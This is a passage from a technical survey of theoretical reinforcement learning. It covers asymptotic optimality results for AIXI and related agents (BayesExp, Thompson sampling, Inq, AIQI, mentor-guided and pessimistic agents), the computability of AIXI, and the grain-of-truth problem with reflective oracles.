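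In that proof, the corridor button starts to give reward only after the agent's last visit, so the agent never notices the change and falls short by 1/2 at every step from then on. The average shortfall and the expected shortfall therefore also tend to 1/2, so AIXI meets none of the three definitions.

Lattimore and Hutter extend this method to non-Bayesian policies. They assume that a policy is optimal in one environment, deduce that it must eventually stop a certain kind of exploration there, and construct a second environment in which that exploration would have earned more reward.

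No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal, as an example with γ = 0.9 shows. Suppose pressing left gives 0.5 and pressing right gives 0. Three consecutive presses of right take up 27 per cent of the discount weight, so an agent about to make them falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.13. A strongly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs. Now suppose a second environment is identical until some step T after the last run, but from T on, the third consecutive press of right gives 1, as does every press of right after it. The policy never makes three such presses, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and earns at most 0.5. At every step from T on, switching to right permanently would be worth at least 0.81, so the policy always falls short by at least 0.31. The same argument works for any computable discount function, with runs of a different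 length.

Leike stresses that this result holds only for deterministic policies. The argument does not apply to a randomised policy that presses right with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, independently of its earlier actions. The probability of three presses in a row is then about 1/t, which is large enough that they keep recurring forever, while the expected loss at any one step goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a policy that is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, provided its horizon is bounded.

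No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy does not take, so the policy always earns 0 when it could have earned 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complex as the policy, and they consider it a serious threat mainly in an adversarial world.

### How the horizon decides

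If policies need not be computable, whether weak optimality is possible depends on the discount function. A weakly optimal agent may explore forever, as long as the fraction of its time spent exploring approaches zero.

Let the reward at step k have weight 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight then falls on the next t steps. Suppose pressing left gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing right gives 0.25. Pressing right from step t to step 2t takes up half of the agent's steps so far, and Lattimore and Hutter calculate that the average shortfall at the end of such a run is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many of these runs. After the last one, we can change the environment so that another such run would make every later press of right give a reward of 1. Pressing right would then be worth at least 5/8, while the policy earns at most 1/2. So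 no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discount function.

Under geometric discounting, the effective horizon is constant, so the runs that matter have a fixed length. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that, at step t, starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but with natural logarithms they take up only about 95 of the first million steps on average. This policy is weakly optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment.

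According to Leike, weak optimality remains possible if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, and becomes impossible for deterministic policies if it grows in proportion to it. A growing horizon is exactly what a Bayes-optimal agent needs in ergodic processes:

| Weight of the reward at step k | Effective horizon | Bayes-optimal agent for a class of finite ergodic processes | Weak optimality of some deterministic policy in all computable environments |
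|---|---|---|---|
| γ^k | Constant | May fail | Possible |
| e^(−√k)/√k | Grows like √k | Converges | Possible |
| 1/k² | Grows in proportion to k | Converges | Impossible |

For a given ergodic process and desired accuracy, an experiment of fixed length is enough, and it takes up a smaller share of a longer horizon. But no fixed length is enough for all computable environments, because for any horizon the agent has, some environment requires an experiment that takes up a substantial part of it.

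### Optimal inside a trap

All three definitions compare the agent with the best policy after the same history, so they don't count what the agent has already lost. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately entered a "hell" it can't escape, and they think this is unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* (2020) makes the same point about strong optimality, observing that the optimal policy would do just as poorly from inside the trap.

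With the one-way button, the definitions even require the agent to risk the trap. If right leads to a reward of 1, an agent that always presses left falls short by 1/2 forever. To be asymptotically optimal in both environments, the agent must therefore press right eventually. If right leads to a reward of 0, every policy is equally bad from then on, and the agent counts as optimal. This requirement holds however unlikely the good environment is. Suppose the bad environment has prior weight 0.999. Pressing right for the first time then has value 0.001 in the mixture, while always pressing left has value 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent sensibly keeps pressing left, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

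Failing to be asymptotically optimal is therefore not always a fault. The failure is more serious with the untried button, where the agent could have given up one reward to learn how to double all later ones.

The definitions also don't limit how long an agent can take to converge. It could waste its first billion steps and still be strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

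Leike proves that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its regret per step goes to zero, provided the environment allows it to recover and the discounting meets certain conditions. Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy over the first m steps minus that of the agent, with both starting from step 1. The environment allows recovery if, as t grows, the best value attainable after t − 1 steps of the worst behaviour approaches the best value attainable after t − 1 steps of optimal behaviour. The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the horizon must become negligible relative to the agent's age.

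The converse is false. The agent that presses the bad button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 10 after a thousand steps, but its shortfall does not converge to zero.

Finite ergodic Markov decision processes meet Leike's recovery condition when the horizon grows, and the weights e^(−√k)/√k meet his conditions on discounting. The self-optimizing theorem then implies that a Bayes-optimal agent loses a vanishing fraction of the reward it could have earned, provided it uses these weights and its prior is confined to a countable class of such processes.

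## Agents that explore more, and what exploration costs

AIXI's class of environments is too large for the self-optimizing theorem to apply, and AIXI may stop exploring too soon. Several later agents also treat every computable environment as possible, but use a different decision rule. Most update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does, but sometimes take an action that does not maximize value in the mixture.

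Random exploration can fail if it becomes rare too quickly. An agent that presses a random button with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that it can miss whatever an environment reveals only at rare moments. If a button works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of random presses at those steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 over an infinite life. The agents below mostly explore according to how much they still have to learn.

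### Exploring while there is information to gain

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, measures learning by information gain. If the history h grows by a stretch h′, the gain is

Σ w(ν | hh′) ln [ w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) ],

which is zero when the posterior has not moved. The agent can't know in advance what it will learn, but it can calculate how much it expects to learn from following a given policy. BayesExp compares this expected gain with a threshold εₜ that falls to zero over time. At step t it proceeds as follows:

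1. It finds the policy with the highest expected information gain over the effective horizon, here the number of steps after which a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount weight is left.
2. If that gain exceeds εₜ, it follows the policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise it takes one action that maximizes value in ξ, then starts again.

At γ = 0.9, AIXI never presses an untried button that it believes always gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise always gives nothing. One press would settle which is true, for an expected information gain of 0.05 ln(1/0.05) + 0.95 ln(1/0.95), or about 0.199 nats. With the threshold εₜ = t^(−1/3), BayesExp starts to explore at step 128. It explores for 16 steps, although one would be enough, and then keeps to the better button.

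The expected gain of a policy π is also the average, over the environments, of how badly ξ predicts each one:

gain(π, h) = Σ w(ν | h) D(ν, ξ | π, h),

where D is the relative entropy, the expected excess log loss of ξ over the coming steps if ν is true and π acts. No term is negative, so if no policy offers a gain above εₜ, then

D(μ, ξ | π, h) ≤ εₜ / w(μ | h) for every policy π.

The bound also covers policies the agent does not follow. With a posterior weight of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.0001, D is at most 0.002, so ξ and μ differ by at most about 0.03 in the probability of any event within the horizon. AIXI's forecasts for actions it does not take have no such bound.

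Lattimore proved, and Leike restates, that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of its class. The theorem requires that the effective horizon never shrinks, and that the horizon divided by the threshold becomes negligible relative to the agent's age t. A suitable threshold exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than t.

The ratio matters because it limits the share of time the agent spends exploring. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to be gained is also finite. With an entropy of 10 nats and a threshold that is still at least 0.01 at step 1,000,000, the agent starts at most 1,000 exploration phases by then, on average over the mixture. At 44 steps each, they take up at most 4.4 per cent of its time. In the true environment alone, the expected number of phases can be larger by a factor of 1/w(μ). With a weight of 2^(−20), the bound is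 too loose to limit exploration in the first million steps, but the share of time spent exploring still goes to zero.

### Acting on a sampled environment

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 method for bandit problems. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter analyse a version for general environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent repeats two steps:

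1. It draws an environment ρ at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights.
2. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, defined by a fraction εₜ that falls to zero.

With the untried button, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of selecting the environment in which the button gives 1. If the agent draws that environment, it presses the button and learns the truth. The probability that it has not drawn that environment after 100 draws is 0.6 per cent. Under Thompson sampling, a dogmatic prior can delay exploration but not prevent it, because the true environment keeps a positive weight and the agent continues to draw it.

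The theorem covers any countable class with positive prior weights. For every μ in the class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero. This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean, and the theorem guarantees it regardless of how fast the horizon grows.

Leike explains the result by sorting the environments ρ that the agent might draw according to how they compare with the true environment μ. If the optimal policy for ρ is also nearly optimal in μ, the agent loses little by following it. If ρ predicts more reward than μ can deliver, the agent follows ρ's policy, receives less than predicted, and shifts weight away from ρ. If ρ predicts too little reward, the error is harder to detect, since ρ's optimal policy may produce the same percepts in μ. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose policies do well in μ, and then it receives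 more reward than is possible under ρ. This argument is easy to make rigorous for deterministic environments. In random ones, a low reward may just be bad luck, so the proof instead bounds the distance between the environments' predictions.

Thompson sampling can lose much more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, in expectation under the prior. In an example of Leike's, the first button always gives slightly less than 1, say 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other buttons gives 1 while the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent at γ = 0.9 keeps pressing the first button, and over 100 steps it loses a total of 1 compared with always pressing the best button. Thompson sampling tries about 50 worthless buttons before it finds the best one, even if it presses each only once, so it loses about 50.

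Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike's theorem shows that it is optimal in mean, which does not imply weak asymptotic optimality, and his thesis leaves open whether the weak form holds.

### Following the best promise

Sunehag and Hutter (2015) study optimistic agents, which always act on the most promising hypothesis. In a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent selects the environment with the highest optimal value among those that fit the history. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until a percept rules the environment out, then selects again.

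With γ = 0.9 and a class of 100 environments, the agent falls more than 0.01 short of the best attainable value in μ on at most 4,356 steps, however long it runs. The true environment always fits the history, so the predicted value is never below the best attainable value. If the prediction holds for the next 44 steps, the agent receives at least the predicted value minus 0.01. It can therefore fall short by more than 0.01 only during the 44 steps before a contradiction, and there can be at most 99 contradictions. None of the guarantees for BayesExp or Thompson sampling includes such a bound.

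When environments are random, the agent can drop an environment once the history's probability under it falls below z times the highest probability under any candidate. With 100 candidates, the chance of ever dropping the true environment is then at most 99z, which is just under 1 per cent for z = 0.0001.

The bound requires a finite class. AIXI's class always contains an environment that fits the history so far and in which a few more presses of an unrewarding button lead to a reward of 1 forever. A purely optimistic agent would pursue one such reward after another. Optimism therefore gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes.

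### Inq and strong optimality

BayesExp and Thompson sampling both commit to a policy for a whole horizon at a time. Leike shows that this commitment prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal. In his example, pressing left in the starting state gives a reward of 0.5. Pressing right gives no reward and leads to a second state, where pressing right again might lead to something better. In the true environment it never does, and only lengthens the way back. At γ = 0.9, an agent in the second state should go back, which has a value of 0.45. Thompson sampling keeps going right because it is still following the policy for the environment it sampled, and this has a value of at most 0.405. With probability 1, it makes this mistake infinitely often.

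Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, can abandon an exploration halfway. An expedition of length m is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq considers the expeditions of every length that start now, and also those that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G },

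where G is the expected gain of the expedition at its start and η is a constant. With the remaining probability it maximizes value in ξ. Each length m has at most m possible starting points, so its probabilities add up to at most 1/(m(m + 1)), and the sum over all lengths is at most 1.

Inq makes a new random decision at every step of an expedition. For a given three-step expedition, each decision has a probability of at most 1/36, so the probability that these decisions carry Inq through all three steps is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because if an agent had to finish every long expedition it started, its value would plummet infinitely often.

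Their theorem says that, with probability 1, the value of Inq's policy converges to the best attainable value in the true environment. It has these conditions:

1. The class is countable and contains μ, and every member has positive prior weight.
2. The prior has finite entropy. Weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) with ε > 0 satisfy this, and they fall slightly faster with complexity than the usual 2^(−K(ν)).
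3. The effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

The proof relies on the fact that the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. If ρₜ is the probability of starting the best m-step expedition at step t, then the expected sum of ρₜ^(m+1) over all steps is at most mη times the entropy of the prior, divided by w(μ). Because this bound is finite, ρₜ must go to zero. That can happen only if every expedition becomes uninformative, so ξ eventually predicts the outcome of any course of action correctly for any fixed number of steps ahead.

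The comparison that fails for AIXI then works for Inq. The best policy for μ has nearly the same value in ξ as in μ. The best policy for ξ does at least as well in ξ as the best policy for μ, and its value in μ is nearly the same as its value in ξ. Inq follows the best policy for ξ almost all the time, so its value in μ is close to the best attainable.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that the theorem would fail with an unbounded horizon, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent can learn about the more distant future. They tentatively suspect that no agent could then be strongly optimal in every computable environment, but they leave the question open. Even with a bounded horizon, no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all of these environments.

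They also tested a computable approximation of Inq in small grid worlds, where one cell dispensed a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. This was probably because Thompson sampling acted at random whenever it sampled an environment whose dispenser was beyond its planning horizon of six steps.

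### Predicting returns instead of percepts

Kim and Lee (2026) introduce an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It predicts its own return, which is the discounted sum of its next H rewards, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. At each step:

1. For each action, AIQI forecasts the return it would get by taking that action now and then continuing as it normally behaves.
2. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest expected return.
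3. With probability τ, it picks an action at random.

The forecasts come from a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors. Since a return is only known H steps later, AIQI runs N mixtures in rotation, with N at least H. Each mixture learns from the returns at every N-th step.

AIQI can learn a multi-step plan without planning. For example, a box might have two buttons, left and right. Left always gives a reward of 0.5. Right gives nothing on the first press, then 1 on each further press until left is pressed again. At first, AIQI may forecast a low return for right because it usually goes back to left afterward. But it sometimes presses right at random, and it then discovers that pressing right again gives more than left. Once it keeps pressing right after the first press, its forecast for the first press rises too.

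The claimed result is strong asymptotic ε-optimality, meaning that with probability 1 the shortfall in value eventually stays below any given level above ε. Under geometric discounting, the designer must choose τ at most ε(1 − γ)/10 and M at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)). H must be long enough that the discount weight beyond it is at most ε(1 − γ)/10, and N must be at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent can choose at random on at most 0.1 per cent of steps (τ) and needs at least 1,000 levels of return (M), a horizon of 66 steps (H) and 104 mixtures (N).

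This guarantee is weaker than Inq's because the shortfall need not go to zero. It requires a randomized policy. Kim and Lee note that Lattimore and Hutter's earlier proof that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal also shows that none can be ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4.

The random presses also make learning slow. With two buttons and τ = 0.001, the probability that AIQI will press the button it does not prefer three times in a row, starting at any given time, is about one in eight billion. Inq would try such a sequence more often if it expected to learn from it.

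The strictest condition is the grain of truth. The mixtures must contain the correct forecast of the returns that AIQI will get from its own policy, and that policy depends on the mixtures. For AIXI, the class only has to contain the environment. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

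AIQI may also misjudge an action's return when it learns from another agent's behaviour. If it watches an agent that presses right on only 10 per cent of steps, it learns that right is usually followed by left, so it forecasts a low return for right on a cold box. A planner with a model of the box could infer from the same data that it should keep pressing right. Kim and Lee prove that this kind of problem prevents AIQI from being self-optimizing.

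### When good behaviour in the long run limits regret

Because of traps, no agent can have sublinear regret (regret that becomes negligible relative to the number of steps m) in every environment of AIXI's class. In the irreversible choice between two buttons, a policy that presses left first with probability p has regret (1 − p)m in one environment and pm in the other, so its regret is at least m/2 in at least one of them.

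The picture improves if the true environment is recoverable in Leike's sense, so that late in life even long misbehaviour has hardly lowered the best attainable value. To prove that optimality in mean then implies sublinear regret, Leike compares the agent with the best policy for the first m steps. Let dₖ be the difference between their expected rewards at step k. Late in life, recoverability means that the rival's history is worth hardly more than the agent's. Optimality in mean implies that the agent gets nearly everything its own history is worth. So from some step t₀ on, the discounted average of all later differences stays below a small number ε. Leike turns this into a bound on the plain sum:

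d₁ + … + dₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the number of steps after step m that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight.

With weights of e^(−√k)/√k, a million steps, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, H is about 9,230 and the bound is about 29,300, or 0.03 per step. The bound includes the last term because the discounted averages extend beyond step m, so later gains may have offset losses before m.

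This argument needs each condition on discounting. If some steps had zero weight, the agent could waste them without lowering its value, and it could do almost the same if the weights swung between high and low. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, the last term would remain a fixed share of m, and the agent might spend a fixed share of its life exploring. Geometric weights meet all three conditions, but they make recoverability hard to satisfy, because a mistake that takes ten steps to undo affects the same share of the remaining weight at any age. Bandits are still recoverable, because past presses do not affect later rewards.

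Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class, given suitable discounting. Only the true environment has to be recoverable, so other environments in the class may contain traps. The self-optimizing theorem, by contrast, restricts the whole class. On an ordinary bandit, AIXI may choose an inferior arm forever, while the share of reward that Thompson sampling loses with the same prior shrinks toward zero.

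(Without recoverability, even an agent that knows μ can have linear regret. If left gives 1 once and nothing afterwards, while right gives nothing once and 1 ever after, an agent with γ = 0.4 correctly prefers left, and its regret after m steps is m − 2.)

### Trying everything, including the fatal

Late in its life, an agent that is strongly optimal to within ε in every environment is also Bayes-optimal to within ε. Kim and Lee prove this from the fact that the shortfall in ξ is at most the posterior average of the shortfalls in the individual environments. How much the agent loses by exploring, compared with behaving like AIXI, therefore depends on the history it has reached by then, which may include a disaster.

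*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that this is no accident. The theorem has two premises:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, one of which is the true environment.
2. The agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again (the "No Heaven" assumption).

Then, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability.

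The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every sequence of actions infinitely often, provided the situation for it keeps recurring. Suppose the agent stopped trying some sequence. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent tries the sequence again, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never tries the sequence again in the second one either. It is repeatedly one attempt away from a value of 1 there, so it is not asymptotically optimal. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004 per cent.

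A version of the result for weakly optimal agents requires the dangerous opportunity to recur on a positive share of all steps. The paper adds that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven assumption. AIQI also tries everything, and does so more directly, because its random presses never become rarer. If one of two buttons permanently jams the box and τ is 0.001, AIQI has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of pressing that button at random on each step. Its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without jamming the box is below 1 per cent.

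The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible, on the grounds that a capable agent in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself. The formal condition is weaker than the word suggests, because it is also met by a box with no dangerous buttons and by an environment in which the risk of each attempt shrinks towards zero. The theorem implies that the agent will be destroyed only where a danger of fixed size remains within reach, and it does not specify when.

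AIXI can avoid this fate because it uses its prior to judge whether each experiment is worthwhile. In the paper's example, one action always gives 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but that step may never come. "Never" has a prior weight of one half. At γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the outset raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the weight of "never" is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. AIXI therefore stays with the safe action from then on, and will miss the improvement if it comes later. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep checking. The paper calls AIXI's choice reasonable, given what constant checking leads to.

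### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent that must not try everything itself needs another source of information. The same paper presents Mentee, an agent that explores by letting a mentor act. The mentor might be a human or an existing system that people trust. Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might follow. It usually takes the action with the highest value in its mixture, but sometimes it lets the mentor choose instead. The probability that it does so depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor.

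Mentee's long-run value is at least its mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. These results require a bounded horizon, finite-entropy priors, and classes that contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor need not be close to optimal. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

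A mentor could instead supervise the agent and block dangerous actions. According to the paper, this is the better solution if the mentor reliably recognises such actions, but mentors probably can't always do so. A person may never carry out some complicated and fatal series of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when an agent begins it.

Mentee is cautious only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it maximizes expected value, as AIXI does. Suppose the left button gives 0.5, and an untried right button gives 1 forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends all reward. Pressing right has an expected value of 0.9 under the mixture, so Mentee presses it despite the 10% chance of losing all future reward.

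Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) changes this part of the rule as well. Their pessimistic agent takes the most credible environments, enough to cover a chosen share of the posterior, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. If the share is 95 per cent, the set has to include the environment with the fatal button, so the agent presses left. It too defers to a mentor with a probability that goes to zero, and in the long run its value is at least the mentor's. Under an assumption about its class of environments, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before.

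Neither agent is guaranteed to approach the best attainable value. Suppose the left button gives 0.5 and the mentor always presses it. The right button is harmless and gives either 1 every time, with probability 0.2, or nothing every time. At γ = 0.9, Mentee values trying the right button at 0.56, so it presses right and may surpass its mentor. The pessimistic agent values the same trial at 0.45, its value if the button gives nothing, so it presses left. The mentor never presses right either, so even if that button gives 1, the agent never finds out and gets 0.5 forever, the same as its mentor.

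## The assumption that the true environment is in the class

If the true environment μ has prior weight zero, every bound that contains 1/w(μ) becomes infinite. AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and Mentee therefore all need μ to be in their class. AIXI's class contains every lower semicomputable environment, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls the assumption that μ is among them "rather weak" because the class is so large.

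The best case for the assumption comes from physics. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate the known laws of nature to any desired accuracy, and nobody has found a physical process that solves a problem no program can solve. The class includes random environments, so randomness in physics is consistent with the assumption. If the whole universe follows laws of this kind, the percepts an agent receives also follow a computable rule, however complicated. No experiment could settle this conjecture about nature, because every finite record of percepts fits some program.

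A bigger difficulty is that AIXI itself is incomputable, so nothing in a computable universe can be an AIXI. If a universe contained two AIXIs, each would have something in its environment that no program can reproduce. Computable physics therefore supports the assumption for an AIXI outside the universe, but not for one that shares the universe with another AIXI.

### How incomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. Suppose some program computed AIXI's policy. Another program could then use it to define an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever from its first deviation onward. This environment would be in the class, with some weight w. AIXI would earn nothing there, so by on-policy convergence its value in the mixture would fall towards 0. But deviating there is worth 1, so,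 as in Orseau's proof, the best value in the mixture would never fall below w. This is a contradiction, because AIXI's value in the mixture is by definition the best one.

Some incomputable functions are still limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Solomonoff's forecasts are limit computable because each is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate from below. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no algorithm can approach it and it can't guide practical research.

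AIXI as Hutter's book defines it fails this test for two reasons. First, two actions may have equal values. Either will do in that case, but establishing that the values are equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values, because two approximations may agree to a million digits and still differ later. Second, the iterative value counts only rewards from histories that continue forever, and no finite computation can determine whether a program will keep printing percepts.

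An agent that accepts any action with nearly the best value doesn't need to detect ties, and the recursive value counts rewards as they arrive. With both changes, AIXI has a limit-computable version whose value in ξ is always within ε of the best. The ε can even shrink to zero over time at any computable rate. For an infinite horizon with computable discounting, Leike and Hutter's results are:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
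|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines, for some ε |
| AIXI, recursive value | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable on every universal machine |
| Agent that knows its environment, a computable one that never stops | Limit computable | Computable |

A limit-computable agent is still far from practical. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which even a near-optimal agent can tell which programs halt, a problem that no program can solve in general. In one environment, the lamp's past flashes encode a number n. The left button then gives 1/2, and the right button gives 1 if the n-th program eventually halts. If it doesn't, the percepts stop. The mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary ξ a weight of 1/8. With one reward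 left, this environment contributes 1/4 to the better button's lead and ξ can reduce that lead by at most 1/8, so the better button is worth at least 1/8 more. An agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best value must therefore press right exactly when the program halts.

BayesExp has the same difficulty, because it relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

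### The grain-of-truth problem

Before AIXI existed, game theorists had studied the problem of agents that model each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs, and hold priors over each other's policies. They proved that if every prior gives positive weight to the other players' actual policies (a "grain of truth"), and every player acts Bayes-optimally, then play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching policies while the others keep theirs.

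The condition is hard to meet. It requires a class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that same class, and finding a large class of this kind is the grain-of-truth problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains, for every t, the policy that cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, then defects forever. It also contains the version that never defects first.

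Once either player has defected, an opponent from this class will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. Each choice corresponds to a policy in the class, so the grain-of-truth condition holds.

Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, violates the condition. After both players defect, a patient player who still thinks the opponent may be playing tit-for-tat would cooperate once to restore cooperation, but no policy in the class does this. Leike and colleagues consider the example typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

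### Reflective oracles

An agent that simulates an opponent who is simulating the agent never finishes. To solve this problem, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the reflective oracle in 2015, which AIQI also relies on. This hypothetical device answers whether a program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may itself consult the oracle. If T always halts, the answer must be yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is less. When the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

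The random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could query the oracle on whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the answer is yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, this probability would exceed 1/2, so the answer would have to be yes every time. If q were above 1/2, the answer would have to be no every time, so only q = 1/2 is consistent.

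The oracle also deals with programs that may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The answer must be yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. For p between 0.3 and 0.5, the 2016 definition allows any answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires a single threshold at which the answer switches from yes to no. A threshold of 0.4, for example, divides the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. Every program then defines a full probability distribution.

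Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments defined by programs with access to one fixed reflective oracle, which fills in any missing probability. The mixture over this class, completed by the oracle in the same way, belongs to the class and dominates every member, so on-policy convergence holds as it does for AIXI.

Unlike AIXI's class, this one has room for its own Bayes-optimal agents, because the oracle removes the difficulty with ties. To choose between left and right, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

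(V\*(left) − V\*(right) + 1)/2

and consults the oracle about whether this is more than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent presses left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the answer may be random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the Bayes-optimal policy, and an environment that contains such agents is itself in the class. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for a class that includes every computable policy.

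No reflective oracle is computable, but Leike and colleagues show that one is limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage k it searches for answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), that produce no inconsistency when each program runs for k steps. If a choice has no consistent extension at the next stage, the procedure backtracks and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many choices, so the procedure returns to it finitely often, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle. The 2016 construction covers programs with two output symbols, and Wyeth and colleagues extend it to any finite number.

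### What is proved about play between agents

In the simplest result, the players know the game and each other's policies. Every computable game has policies, computable with the oracle, that are each optimal given the others, even after histories that never occur.

If players know the game but not each other's policies, they have to learn those policies. The 2016 paper treated convergence in this case as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The 2025 paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, acknowledges that the earlier one neither formulated a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly nor proved one, and it gives a proof. It constructs a policy ζ in the class that dominates every other policy in it, as ξ dominates environments. Each player uses ζ to predict every opponent and responds optimally. In an infinitely repeated game, play then eventually resembles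 an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1, for any ε above zero.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the players care almost only about the next round, they end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This happens because the two actions come to have equal value and the oracle breaks the tie at random; the Bayes-optimal rule does not itself require randomizing.

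Two earlier theorems had made such a result look impossible. John Nachbar showed that, in a wide range of repeated games, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once:

1. Players learn to predict each other.
2. The class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
3. For every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
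4. The class always contains a nearly best reply.

The reflective class violates the third condition. It contains a random policy that, at step t, avoids the action of the t-th program in a list whenever that program is deterministic. As a result, no deterministic policy in the class can imitate it forever.

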